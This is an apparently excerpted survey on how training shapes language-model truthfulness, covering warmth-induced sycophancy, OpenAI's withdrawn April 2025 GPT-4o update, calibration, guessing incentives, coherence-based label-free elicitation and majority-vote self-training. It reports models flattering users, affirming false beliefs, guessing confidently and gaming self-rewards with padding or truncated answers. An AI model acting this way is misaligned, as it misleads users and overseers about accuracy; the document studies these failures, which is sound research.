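Sycophancy can also increase when nobody has preferred a false answer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content the same. They then trained five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations, using supervised fine-tuning with no comparisons and no reward model.

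The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across four sets of questions. After the warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase, estimated by regression, was 7.4 points. The range given in the abstract, 10 to 30 points, is well above this average.

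The size of the increase depended on what else the user wrote:

| Added to the question | Increase in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11.0 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. They fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and the changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but their error rates were still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length. Scores on MMLU and school mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model's MMLU score fell by 8.6 points. The warm training had therefore made most of the models less reliable in conversation without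 removing their knowledge.

The researchers compared only 50 rewritten messages with the originals, so GPT-4o may have softened corrections in some of the others. If it did, the models learned to do the same directly from the examples. The result still suggests that preference optimisation could lower accuracy by rewarding warmth, even if no rater chose a false answer over a true one. The experiment didn't test this, and a reward that also penalised errors might prevent it.

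### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also included more recent data and changes to the use of memory.

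Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

The automated tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as the new reward. If users approve of flattery, a more flattering model will score better on both the trial and the reward.

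On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the problem. The next day it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems such as hallucination and deception, even when user trials go well.

The episode shows that user approval can rise as answers get worse, but not how much accuracy fell, because OpenAI published no error rates for the withdrawn version. OpenAI also did not isolate the effect of the thumbs data. That data came from people rating answers to their own prompts, the arrangement that *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* predicts will be most prone to bias.

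### Sycophancy in newer models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 newer models, the most recent from early 2026, on 3,298 messages written to invite inappropriate agreement. The rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. Developers of current chat models commonly use some form of preference training, so the low end of this range suggests that such training doesn't have to produce much sycophancy.

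Inappropriate agreement averaged 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. Placing a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate in every model, by 7.0 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. An unrelated person's profile had little effect.

These rates don't measure how often the models mislead people in ordinary use, because the messages were written to be difficult and the users were synthetic. A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched the human majority on 92% of a sample.

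### Calibration error

A model can express confidence through the probability it gives to an answer or by stating it in words, for example "I'm 90% sure". The usual measure of how well either matches reality is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, one groups answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in bin) × |average confidence − accuracy|

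Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 (75%) | 15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 28 (70%) | 10 points |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second. If all the answers were in one bin, average confidence would be 78% and accuracy 73%, so the error would be 0.05. Calibration errors are therefore comparable only if researchers group the answers in similar ways.

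In OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but the trained model's did not.

The solution formula suggests one way preference optimisation can worsen calibration. Suppose each question has two plausible answers, and the reference model gives the first a probability of 70% and the second 30%. If the first answer is correct on 70% of questions, the model is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose that raters also tend to favour the first answer, and the reward model scores it one point higher than the second. At β = 0.5, the first answer's probability rises to about 95%, but it is still correct on only 70% of questions, so the calibration error rises from zero to about 0.25.

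Yet training raises the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct from 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) to 68%, because the model gives its less likely answer less often. A single training run can thus raise accuracy and make the model's confidence less informative.

### Rewarding confident wording

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that RLHF tends to make models express too much confidence in their answers. The reward models it examined were biased towards answers with high stated confidence, whatever their quality. If a model can gain reward by writing "95%" instead of "60%", it will learn to do so without improving the answer.

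The paper proposes two remedies. One trains the reward model with explicit confidence scores, so that the reward reflects how well stated confidence matches the quality of the answer. The other adjusts each reward according to how it compares with a running average of past rewards. Both reduced calibration error, and the resulting models performed about as well as those trained with standard reinforcement learning.

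These methods judge quality by preference scores, which evidently contained enough information about correctness to improve calibration. But when raters like a wrong answer, the methods have no obvious way to lower the model's confidence in it, so confidence would follow the answer's popularity.

A developer with an answer key can avoid this problem by using the Brier score, a penalty that forecasters have long used. The model states a confidence c with each answer, and the penalty is (c − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60%, 0.33 for stating 90% and 0.40 for stating 100%. The average penalty is lowest when the model states the true probability. Because the penalty depends on y, it is correctness feedback, unlike a reward based only on the model's own certainty.

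### Why guessing pays

Confident errors can also come from the scoring described earlier, which gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues proved that declining to answer is never the best strategy under such scoring, because at least one possible answer always has some chance of earning credit, however uncertain the model is about what the grader will accept.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two widely used multiple-choice exams, have no "I don't know" option. WildBench, which grades answers to real users on a ten-point scale, can give partial credit for uncertainty. But its grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" should score below a fair answer with minor fabrications.

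Grading mistakes add to the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that language models acting as judges sometimes accept long, incorrect solutions, even in mathematics. Such a mistake can earn a model credit for a wrong guess but not for admitting that it doesn't know.

Penalising wrong answers changes when guessing is the best strategy. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being correct is above k/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty.

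The same fault affects training with correctness feedback whenever the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. On the training questions, this reward favours correct guesses over wrong ones. The model can't reuse those answers on new questions, but its tendency to guess can carry over. The increase in invented tools that Yin and colleagues saw after training on mathematics may have a similar cause.

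Preference judgements could in principle discourage guessing, because a rater can rank "I don't know" above a wrong answer. Suppose a guess is correct 30% of the time, and a rater always prefers a correct guess to "I don't know" but prefers "I don't know" to a wrong guess only if they notice the error. A rater who notices half of the errors will choose the guess 65% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5). The rater would have to notice more than 71% of errors to prefer "I don't know" in most comparisons. With raters like Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, who missed most errors in assertive answers, preference training would reward guessing too, and changing the points awarded for each answer would not be enough to fix this.

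## Coherence among answers as a substitute for labels

Because raters miss errors and reward things other than truth, some researchers have tried to judge correctness without them, by how well a model's answers fit together. True statements can't contradict one another, so a set of answers that contains a contradiction must include a mistake. But a set of answers can be consistent and still be entirely wrong.

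### What coherence measures

Coherence is how well a model's answers to different questions fit together and predict one another. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give an exact definition. Put the questions in any order, take the probability the model gives to its first answer, then the probability of the second answer given the first, and so on:

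coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ given a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + ...

The sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set of answers. It is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean a better fit.

Suppose a model is asked whether a person on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye, and whether they could see a motorway. The correct answer to both is no, although many people think the Wall is visible. The Wall is narrower than most motorways, so "yes" for the Wall and "no" for the motorway are hard to reconcile. The table gives the probability of each pair of answers for two made-up models, with the pair's coherence in brackets.

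| Wall | Motorway | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 30% (−1.74) | 40% (−1.32) |
| Yes | No | 25% (−2.00) | 20% (−2.32) |
| No | Yes | 5% (−4.32) | 5% (−4.32) |
| No | No | 40% (−1.32) | 35% (−1.51) |

When answering one question at a time, both models favour "yes" for the Wall and "no" for the motorway, so each gets one answer right. Choosing the most coherent pair of answers corrects model A's answer about the Wall, but changes model B's correct answer about the motorway to match the misconception. Coherence therefore corrects an error when the model's related knowledge is stronger than the error, and spreads the error when that knowledge is weaker.

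Coherence is consistency among a model's answers to different questions, regardless of how well they are written. A majority-vote reward instead compares several answers to the same question. A model that labels every statement "true" can look very predictable, so methods based on coherence need some protection against this.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for consistency in a model's internal activity instead of its answers. Their early method, described in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, is called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). For each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they wrote one version ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No". They recorded the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, for both versions. They then subtracted the average hidden state for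 each ending so that the method would not simply detect the last word.

Finally, they fitted a probe, a simple formula that turns a hidden state into a probability that the statement is true. If p_yes and p_no are the probabilities for the two versions, the loss for each question is

loss = (p_yes + p_no − 1)² + (the smaller of p_yes and p_no)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalises uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss uses no labels, and the language model itself doesn't change.

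CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted to balance the two options, and 83.7% for a probe fitted with correct labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So a model may contain information about the right answer that it does not use in its output.

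The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two verdicts means "true", because swapping them barely changes the loss. For simplicity, Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation was more accurate on the test set. This choice uses a small amount of correctness feedback, but only in the evaluation, and they describe a way to avoid it in principle.

A more serious objection is that many features other than truth satisfy the consistency test. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved this for any yes-or-no property of a question in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For example, a probe that gives p_yes = 1 and p_no = 0 for questions that mention an animal, and the reverse for all others, has a loss of zero, even though its outputs don't depend on which answer is correct.

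The proof shows only that such probes can exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested which ones the method finds. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, the level of chance, and many CCS runs detected the added word perfectly. When the prompts instead included the opinion of an expert called Alice, the probes learned to predict her opinion.

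CCS also made similar predictions to principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most and does not require consistency between a statement and its negation. So CCS probably worked in the original tests because truth was the most prominent difference left in the data, and the consistency requirement contributed little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping similar examples and normalising each group separately to remove distracting features before the search.

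### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger requirement. (Wen also led the disputed reading experiment described earlier, with a different team.) Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization or ICM, looks for a set of labels in which a base model can predict each label from all the others. It scores a set of labels as

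score = α × (sum of log P(each label given all the other labelled examples)) − number of contradictions

The constant α, initially 50, sets the weight of predictability relative to logic. The contradictions come from simple rules that a developer supplies, for instance that two different answers to the same sum can't both be correct. There are too many possible sets of labels to score them all, so ICM searches step by step:

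1. Choose a few examples, typically eight, and label them at random.
2. Pick another example, usually one with a logical connection to those already labelled. It may also be one that already has a label, so the search can correct earlier mistakes.
3. Show the base model the other labelled examples and take the label it finds most probable.
4. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keep the pair with the best score.
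5. Accept the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, accept it with a probability that shrinks with the size of the fall and as the search goes on.
6. Once the examples have labels, train the model on them, or put them in its prompt.

The search accepts some changes that lower the score, which keeps it from getting stuck early. With the published settings, a five-point drop has a 61% chance of acceptance at the first step and about a 2% chance after a thousand steps.

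Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Exactly one of the first two statements should be true, and exactly one of the last two. The table adds made-up probabilities to their example and uses natural logarithms and an α of 50. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice.

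| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.50 | 0 | −138.6 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | 4 | −14.3 |

The labels in the second row are all wrong, but each one still helps predict the others. They score lower than the correct labels only because the model would have to treat "harmless" as meaning the opposite. The labels in the third row follow no consistent rule, so knowing some of them doesn't help predict the rest.

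With these numbers, labelling everything "true" gets the best score, because the model can easily continue a run of identical labels and α outweighs the four contradictions. Wen and colleagues likewise found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so ICM also repairs them directly.

### ICM's results

In the main experiments, Llama 3.1 base models judged solutions to GSM8K mathematics problems, answers to TruthfulQA questions and pairs of responses to user requests from Alpaca. A fourth task was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. The table shows accuracy on each task. The supplied labels are reference labels, except for Alpaca, where each came from one human annotator.

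| Task | No training | ICM | Supplied labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | – | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | – |

ICM came within about one point of reference labels on three tasks and beat ordinary human labels on the fourth. Human annotators were right only about 60% of the time on the blog posts. The model had evidently learned patterns that people don't notice, so human labels would have been a poor measure of what it could do.

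In all four tasks the model judged existing texts, so these results don't show that it would write more accurate answers. The Alpaca test counts a judgement as correct if it matches the majority of four human labels, so it measures agreement with human preferences, not truth.

ICM's mistakes seem to do less damage than random ones. Wen and colleagues took correct labels and flipped some at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models prompted with ICM's labels still did substantially better. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels are easier to learn from because they are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, any shared errors would also be easier to learn.

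To test ICM on a larger scale, the team had a base version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of responses for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and fitted a reward model to the labels. They then used reinforcement learning to train one assistant against this reward model and another against a reward model fitted to Anthropic's own human labels. A third reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, scored both assistants. The two assistants did equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

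Those scores measure preference, so they can't show which assistant was more accurate. But the human labels worked better in mathematics and code, where correctness probably matters most to the score. The reward model trained on human labels was also better at picking the right response on two difficult test sets, including one on mathematics, where it reached 66% and most of the others were close to guessing.

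ICM can fail completely when nothing prompts the model to use the concept the developer wants. Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as better, and asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. A person couldn't have guessed this rule either, but the same problem arises in less contrived cases, when the model's standard for a good answer differs from the developer's.

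### How much of the gain comes from coherence

A base model may do badly on a test because the format is unfamiliar. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, therefore tried simpler methods on the same tasks. They put a few examples with random labels into the prompt, which alone closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between the untrained model and a prompt full of correct labels. Random labels contain no information about which answers are correct, so much of the gap must reflect unfamiliarity with the task.

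They then fed the model's predictions back as examples for the next round and removed contradictions between rounds. This closed 83–100% of the gap with prompting and 91–99% of the corresponding gap with fine-tuning. The method does not directly optimise how well the labels predict one another, but it may do so indirectly, because the model sees earlier labels when it chooses new ones.

The label-free methods did much worse when the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. With the larger set, fine-tuning on correct labels improved accuracy by around 10 points, while the label-free methods mostly didn't improve it, and some collapsed to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the model learns something new in larger training runs, which it can't do with a method that only draws on existing knowledge.

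They also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA experiment. ICM's consistency rule for that task requires two answers to the same question to get the same label if their reference labels match. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers to a question about the biggest European city that does not host its national government. The rule requires all four to get the same label, so if the model correctly labels one as false, the other three must also be labelled false. The TruthfulQA result therefore depends partly on reference labels, and the 90.9% is probably too high as a measure of what coherence can achieve without them.

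The team could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would require correct labels to locate it. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched theirs, and one member of their team had earlier replicated the findings with separate code on a different model. But Shrivastava and colleagues report that other researchers had similar difficulties. The claim that simple label-free methods work on these datasets is therefore better supported than the claim that ICM's particular search is needed.

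### Debate as a search for coherence

In debate, copies of a language model argue for opposite answers, and each revises its argument in response to the other's. Usually a judge who knows less than the debaters then decides between them. Debate is meant to make false arguments harder to sustain, because an opponent can point out their flaws. Qiu and colleagues cite evidence, including a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, that debate raises accuracy on factual tasks and helps weaker judges supervise stronger models.

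They describe debate as an exact case of searching for coherence. Their general search method is Gibbs sampling, a statistical technique that here repeatedly picks one question and samples a new answer to it, given the current answers to all the others. A temperature setting controls how strongly the search favours coherent sets of answers. Debate has only two "questions", the case for a claim and the case against it, so at each step one debater rewrites its argument in light of the other's.

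The equivalence covers the exchange of arguments but not the verdict. The search finds pairs of arguments with high joint probability under the model, and every pair contains a case for each side. A judge still has to decide which side is right, and Jones and colleagues found little sign that the truth is easier to argue for. So the theory of coherence can't by itself explain why the judge would choose the true answer.

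ICM is closely related to coherence as Qiu and colleagues define it, but ICM predicts each label from all the others, whereas coherence predicts each answer only from those before it. The difference matters for false beliefs that support one another. Suppose a model assigns a 1% probability to two parts of a conspiracy theory both being true, 99% to both being false, and zero to only one being true. The truth or falsity of either part then settles the other, so ICM's score is zero, the maximum, for both "both true" and "both false". Coherence is about −6.6 for "both true" and −0.01 for "both false". It therefore favours "both false", but only because the model already assigned the conspiracy theory a low probability.

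### The theory and its limits

Coherence can also be understood as compression. An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to more probable messages. For example, a message with a probability of one in eight takes three bits. The most coherent set of answers is therefore the one with the shortest description under the model. Statisticians have long used short descriptions as a form of regularisation, which penalises complicated hypotheses so that a learner doesn't merely fit the examples it has seen.

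Qiu and colleagues use this to bound accuracy. Suppose somebody checks a model's answers to N questions drawn at random from a larger set. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy on the checked questions differs from the accuracy on the full set by at most

√[ (−2 × coherence + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / (2N) ]

With 1,000 checked questions and a δ of 5%, a coherence of −50 for the whole set of answers gives a margin of 23 percentage points, so 90% accuracy on the checked questions guarantees at least 67% overall. With a coherence of −500, the margin is 71 points, and the same accuracy guarantees only 19%. If nobody checks any answers, N is zero and there is no guarantee, however coherent the answers are.

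The paper's main theorem concerns a procedure that maximises accuracy on the checked questions minus a penalty for long descriptions. The worst-case guarantee is best when the probabilities come from the model closest, by KL divergence, to the process that generated the data. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the best available approximation to that process.

That last step is the weakest for questions of truth. Pretraining teaches a model to approximate human writing. If most writers share a misconception, a pretrained model may approximate their writing very well and still favour the false answer.

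The theorem also assumes that δ is small enough for log₂(1/δ) to be much larger than the typical description length. If a typical set of answers takes 50 bits and log₂(1/δ) is 500, the main deduction in the bound is 100 percentage points with 1,000 checked answers and 10 points with 100,000. The theorem further assumes that the order of the questions doesn't affect the total, which is only roughly true of real language models. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that maximising a lower bound doesn't make a method the best in practice, and they did not compare their method with other kinds of regularisation.

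Most methods in use optimise only coherence and omit the full procedure's term for checked answers. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that this gives the same result as the full procedure if the number of unlabelled questions is chosen well. They argue that the pretrained model already contains the effect of its training examples, so answers that fit the model also tend to fit those examples. They call the argument heuristic because it rests on two approximations they haven't proved.

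They call the whole pipeline semi-supervised, a term for learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The search for coherence uses no labels, but the pretrained model has learned from a huge amount of text, much of it correct, which serves as the labelled data. The search could still settle on a coherent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory, but they reply that most such falsehoods conflict with what the model has read. They leave open whether pretraining is enough to single out the truth, and warn that accuracy could suffer badly on subjects that the training data barely covered.

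Their own experiments are small. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct answered 100 GSM8K questions in each run, using its answers to some questions as examples for others. Over 40 rounds, its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round would require an answer key. On separate questions, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%. Meta measured the same model differently and reports 44.4%, so the gain may well come from ability the model already had.

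In another experiment, a model with 0.6 billion parameters scored GPT-5's solutions to hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 wrote some of the solutions honestly and others to be "incorrect but convincing". When the small model scored each solution separately, it gave the convincing wrong ones higher probabilities. But honest solutions to related problems raised one another's probabilities more than the wrong ones did. Scoring solutions together may therefore help detect wrong ones that seem correct alone, although deliberately deceptive solutions may differ from ordinary mistakes.

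Qiu and colleagues also computed coherence using probabilities from different kinds of model. With base models, coherence tracked the quality of other systems' answers better as the models got larger. This trend was weakest with chat models trained on preferences, which might mean that preference training weakens the link between coherence and accuracy. But quality was itself measured by a ranking based on human votes, which covered only eight systems.

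### When something other than truth stands out

Most of these experiments use unusually favourable datasets, with about as many true statements as false ones, a definite answer for every statement, and no feature more prominent than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues built datasets without these advantages for *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They tested CCS and a simpler alternative to ICM, which feeds a model's predictions back into its prompt. They did not run ICM itself, which takes a lot of compute.

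Researchers added distracting features to pairs of GSM8K solutions, one right and one wrong. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of the two, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Agreement is apparently more prominent to the model than punctuation or grammar. If so, replacing raters with coherence doesn't remove the risk of sycophancy, because the model may sort answers by whether someone agrees with them.

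The same problem occurred with real statements. The team used political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each labelled as true or false and by its political leaning. Every method sorted the claims by leaning when the prompt was about leaning, but nearly all of them still sorted the claims more by leaning than by truth when the prompt was about whether the claims were true.

Unbalanced data was another problem. One task scored methods by how often they ranked a random safe sequence of computer commands above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no label-free method scored above 0.75. A probe trained with correct labels on a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, scored 0.87 on the larger of two models but only 0.67 on the smaller. Correctness feedback from an unrelated task can therefore help more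 than coherence among answers on the task being tested.

The team also mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. An ideal method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions, but every method was about equally confident in both. This failure is a particular concern for moral questions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applies ICM to such questions because reference answers are hard to construct.

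Combining many probes, or adding labels from an easier task, helped only in some cases. The experiments used Llama 3.1 models that gave their verdicts without written reasoning, and did not include fine-tuning, so other versions of these methods might be more robust. But a developer would find it hard to tell, because checking whether a method has found truth or some other feature requires correct labels for the same kind of question. Canavan and colleagues point out that these methods are most useful where nobody has such labels.

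## Training a model on its own votes and confidence

Coherence methods compare a model's answers to different questions. Simpler methods take one question at a time and measure how often the model repeats the same answer, or how confident it is in what it writes. Developers can reward the model for either during training, without a rater or an answer key. The effect on accuracy depends on how often the model's most frequent or most confident answer is right, and on how training on one question changes the answers to others.

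### Majority-vote training

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the best-known method, test-time reinforcement learning. The model trains on the same questions it will be tested on, but without their answers. The method has five steps:

1. Sample 64 answers to a question from the current model.
2. Take the most frequent final answer as the label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the label and 0 to the rest.
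4. Train on 32 of the answers, making those that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.
5. Repeat with the updated model, so that the labels change as the model does.

If all the answers agree, they all get the average score, and the question has no effect on the model. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or option letters, so it doesn't directly apply to essays or biographies.

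The table shows how often a single sampled answer was correct before and after this training. AIME 2024 and MATH-500 are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a multiple-choice science exam.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |
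| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

The gains in mathematics were large. On the science exam, none of the six models in the main experiment gained more than five points.

Training can help even when most of the labels are wrong. On AIME 2024, the labels from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial vote were correct on only 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards matched those from an answer key. The model's wrong answers were scattered, and the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the samples, so even when the label was wrong, most wrong answers differed from it and correctly received a reward of 0.

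But the 92% makes the signal look better than it is. If ten samples are all wrong and the most common answer appears twice, eight of the ten rewards are correct. The other two still train the model towards a wrong answer, whereas an answer key would give all ten answers 0 and leave the model unchanged.

### Rewards for certainty

Other methods reward the model for being sure of its words. They use the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token, which measures how spread out those probabilities are:

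H = −(sum over tokens of p × log₂ p)

If two tokens have a probability of 50% each, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has 90% and the other 10%, it is 0.47 bits, and if one token is certain, it is zero. A common reward is the negative of the average entropy over all the tokens in an answer, so the model scores higher when it concentrates probability on fewer tokens. Other versions use the probability of the tokens the model chose.

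These rewards don't need a final answer that a program can extract, so developers can apply them to any text. But they depend on a link between confidence and correctness, which preference training can weaken, as the calibration results showed.

### Sharpening one question

The solution formula from earlier shows what a majority-vote reward does to a single question. Its factor exp(r/β) is e^(1/β) for the majority answer and 1 for every other answer. If the majority answer has a total probability of p, the probabilities add up to p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p before rescaling. Its new probability is therefore

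p' = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

All the other answers shrink by the same factor, (1 − p')/(1 − p). He and colleagues apply the formula repeatedly, starting each round from the model that the previous round produced. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% and a rival that starts at 35% develop as follows:

| Round | Majority answer | Rival answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% |
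| 2 | 83% | 10% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% |

Accuracy on this question rises from 40% to 93% if the majority answer is correct, and falls from 35% to 4% if the rival answer is correct. In a set of only these two kinds of question, average accuracy would rise after three rounds if the majority answer were correct on more than about 37% of them.

A real training step covers only part of this distance, so the table shows an upper limit on the change. The table also assumes a penalty on distance from the previous round's model. If the penalty were on distance from the original reference model instead, the majority answer would stop at 64%.

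He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability approaches 100% if the same answer keeps winning the vote and keeps gaining probability. The trained model would then always give the answer it originally gave most often, and its accuracy would equal the original model's maj@k for large k. This process, called sharpening, makes the model more consistent without teaching it anything new. Certainty rewards also sharpen a model's initial preferences, though they may favour different features of an answer.

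Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error in the vote, and taking more samples reduces only one of them. A small sample may by chance favour an answer that isn't the model's most probable one, and a larger sample makes this less likely. But if the most probable answer is wrong, a larger sample makes the vote more likely to choose it. They note that, in general, a developer can't detect this second kind of error without outside supervision.

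He et al. tested for sharpening by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model, on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with a certainty reward. They tracked the answer from greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. After 100 passes, two answers had gone from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The other 22 stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in them.

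On the two problems that improved, the sample with the highest reward was usually correct even though the greedy answer was wrong at first. The model's confidence in whole answers therefore contained some information that greedy decoding did not use.

### Rise and collapse

Early in training, a model's own votes can be as useful as reference answers. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using either its votes or reference answers. On three sets of competition problems, the model trained on votes at first matched or beat the other. Later, its samples increasingly agreed with one another while its accuracy fell.

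The team varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples for five rewards. Some settings delayed the decline, but nearly all runs eventually got worse. Even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

The rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | Basis for the score | Failure |
|---|---|---|
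| Majority vote | Match with the most frequent answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Average distance of token probabilities from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | Product of the chosen tokens' probabilities | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log probability of the chosen tokens | Repetitive text |

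Multiplying token probabilities penalises long answers. If every token has a probability of 99%, a 10-token answer has a probability of 90% and a 100-token answer only 37%, so a model can raise its reward by leaving out its reasoning.

Averaging entropy over tokens avoids penalising long answers, but it rewards padding. Suppose a 100-token answer has an average entropy of 0.5 bits per token. Adding 100 tokens of predictable repetition, at 0.1 bits each, lowers the average to 0.3 bits. Majority voting avoids both problems because it compares only final answers.

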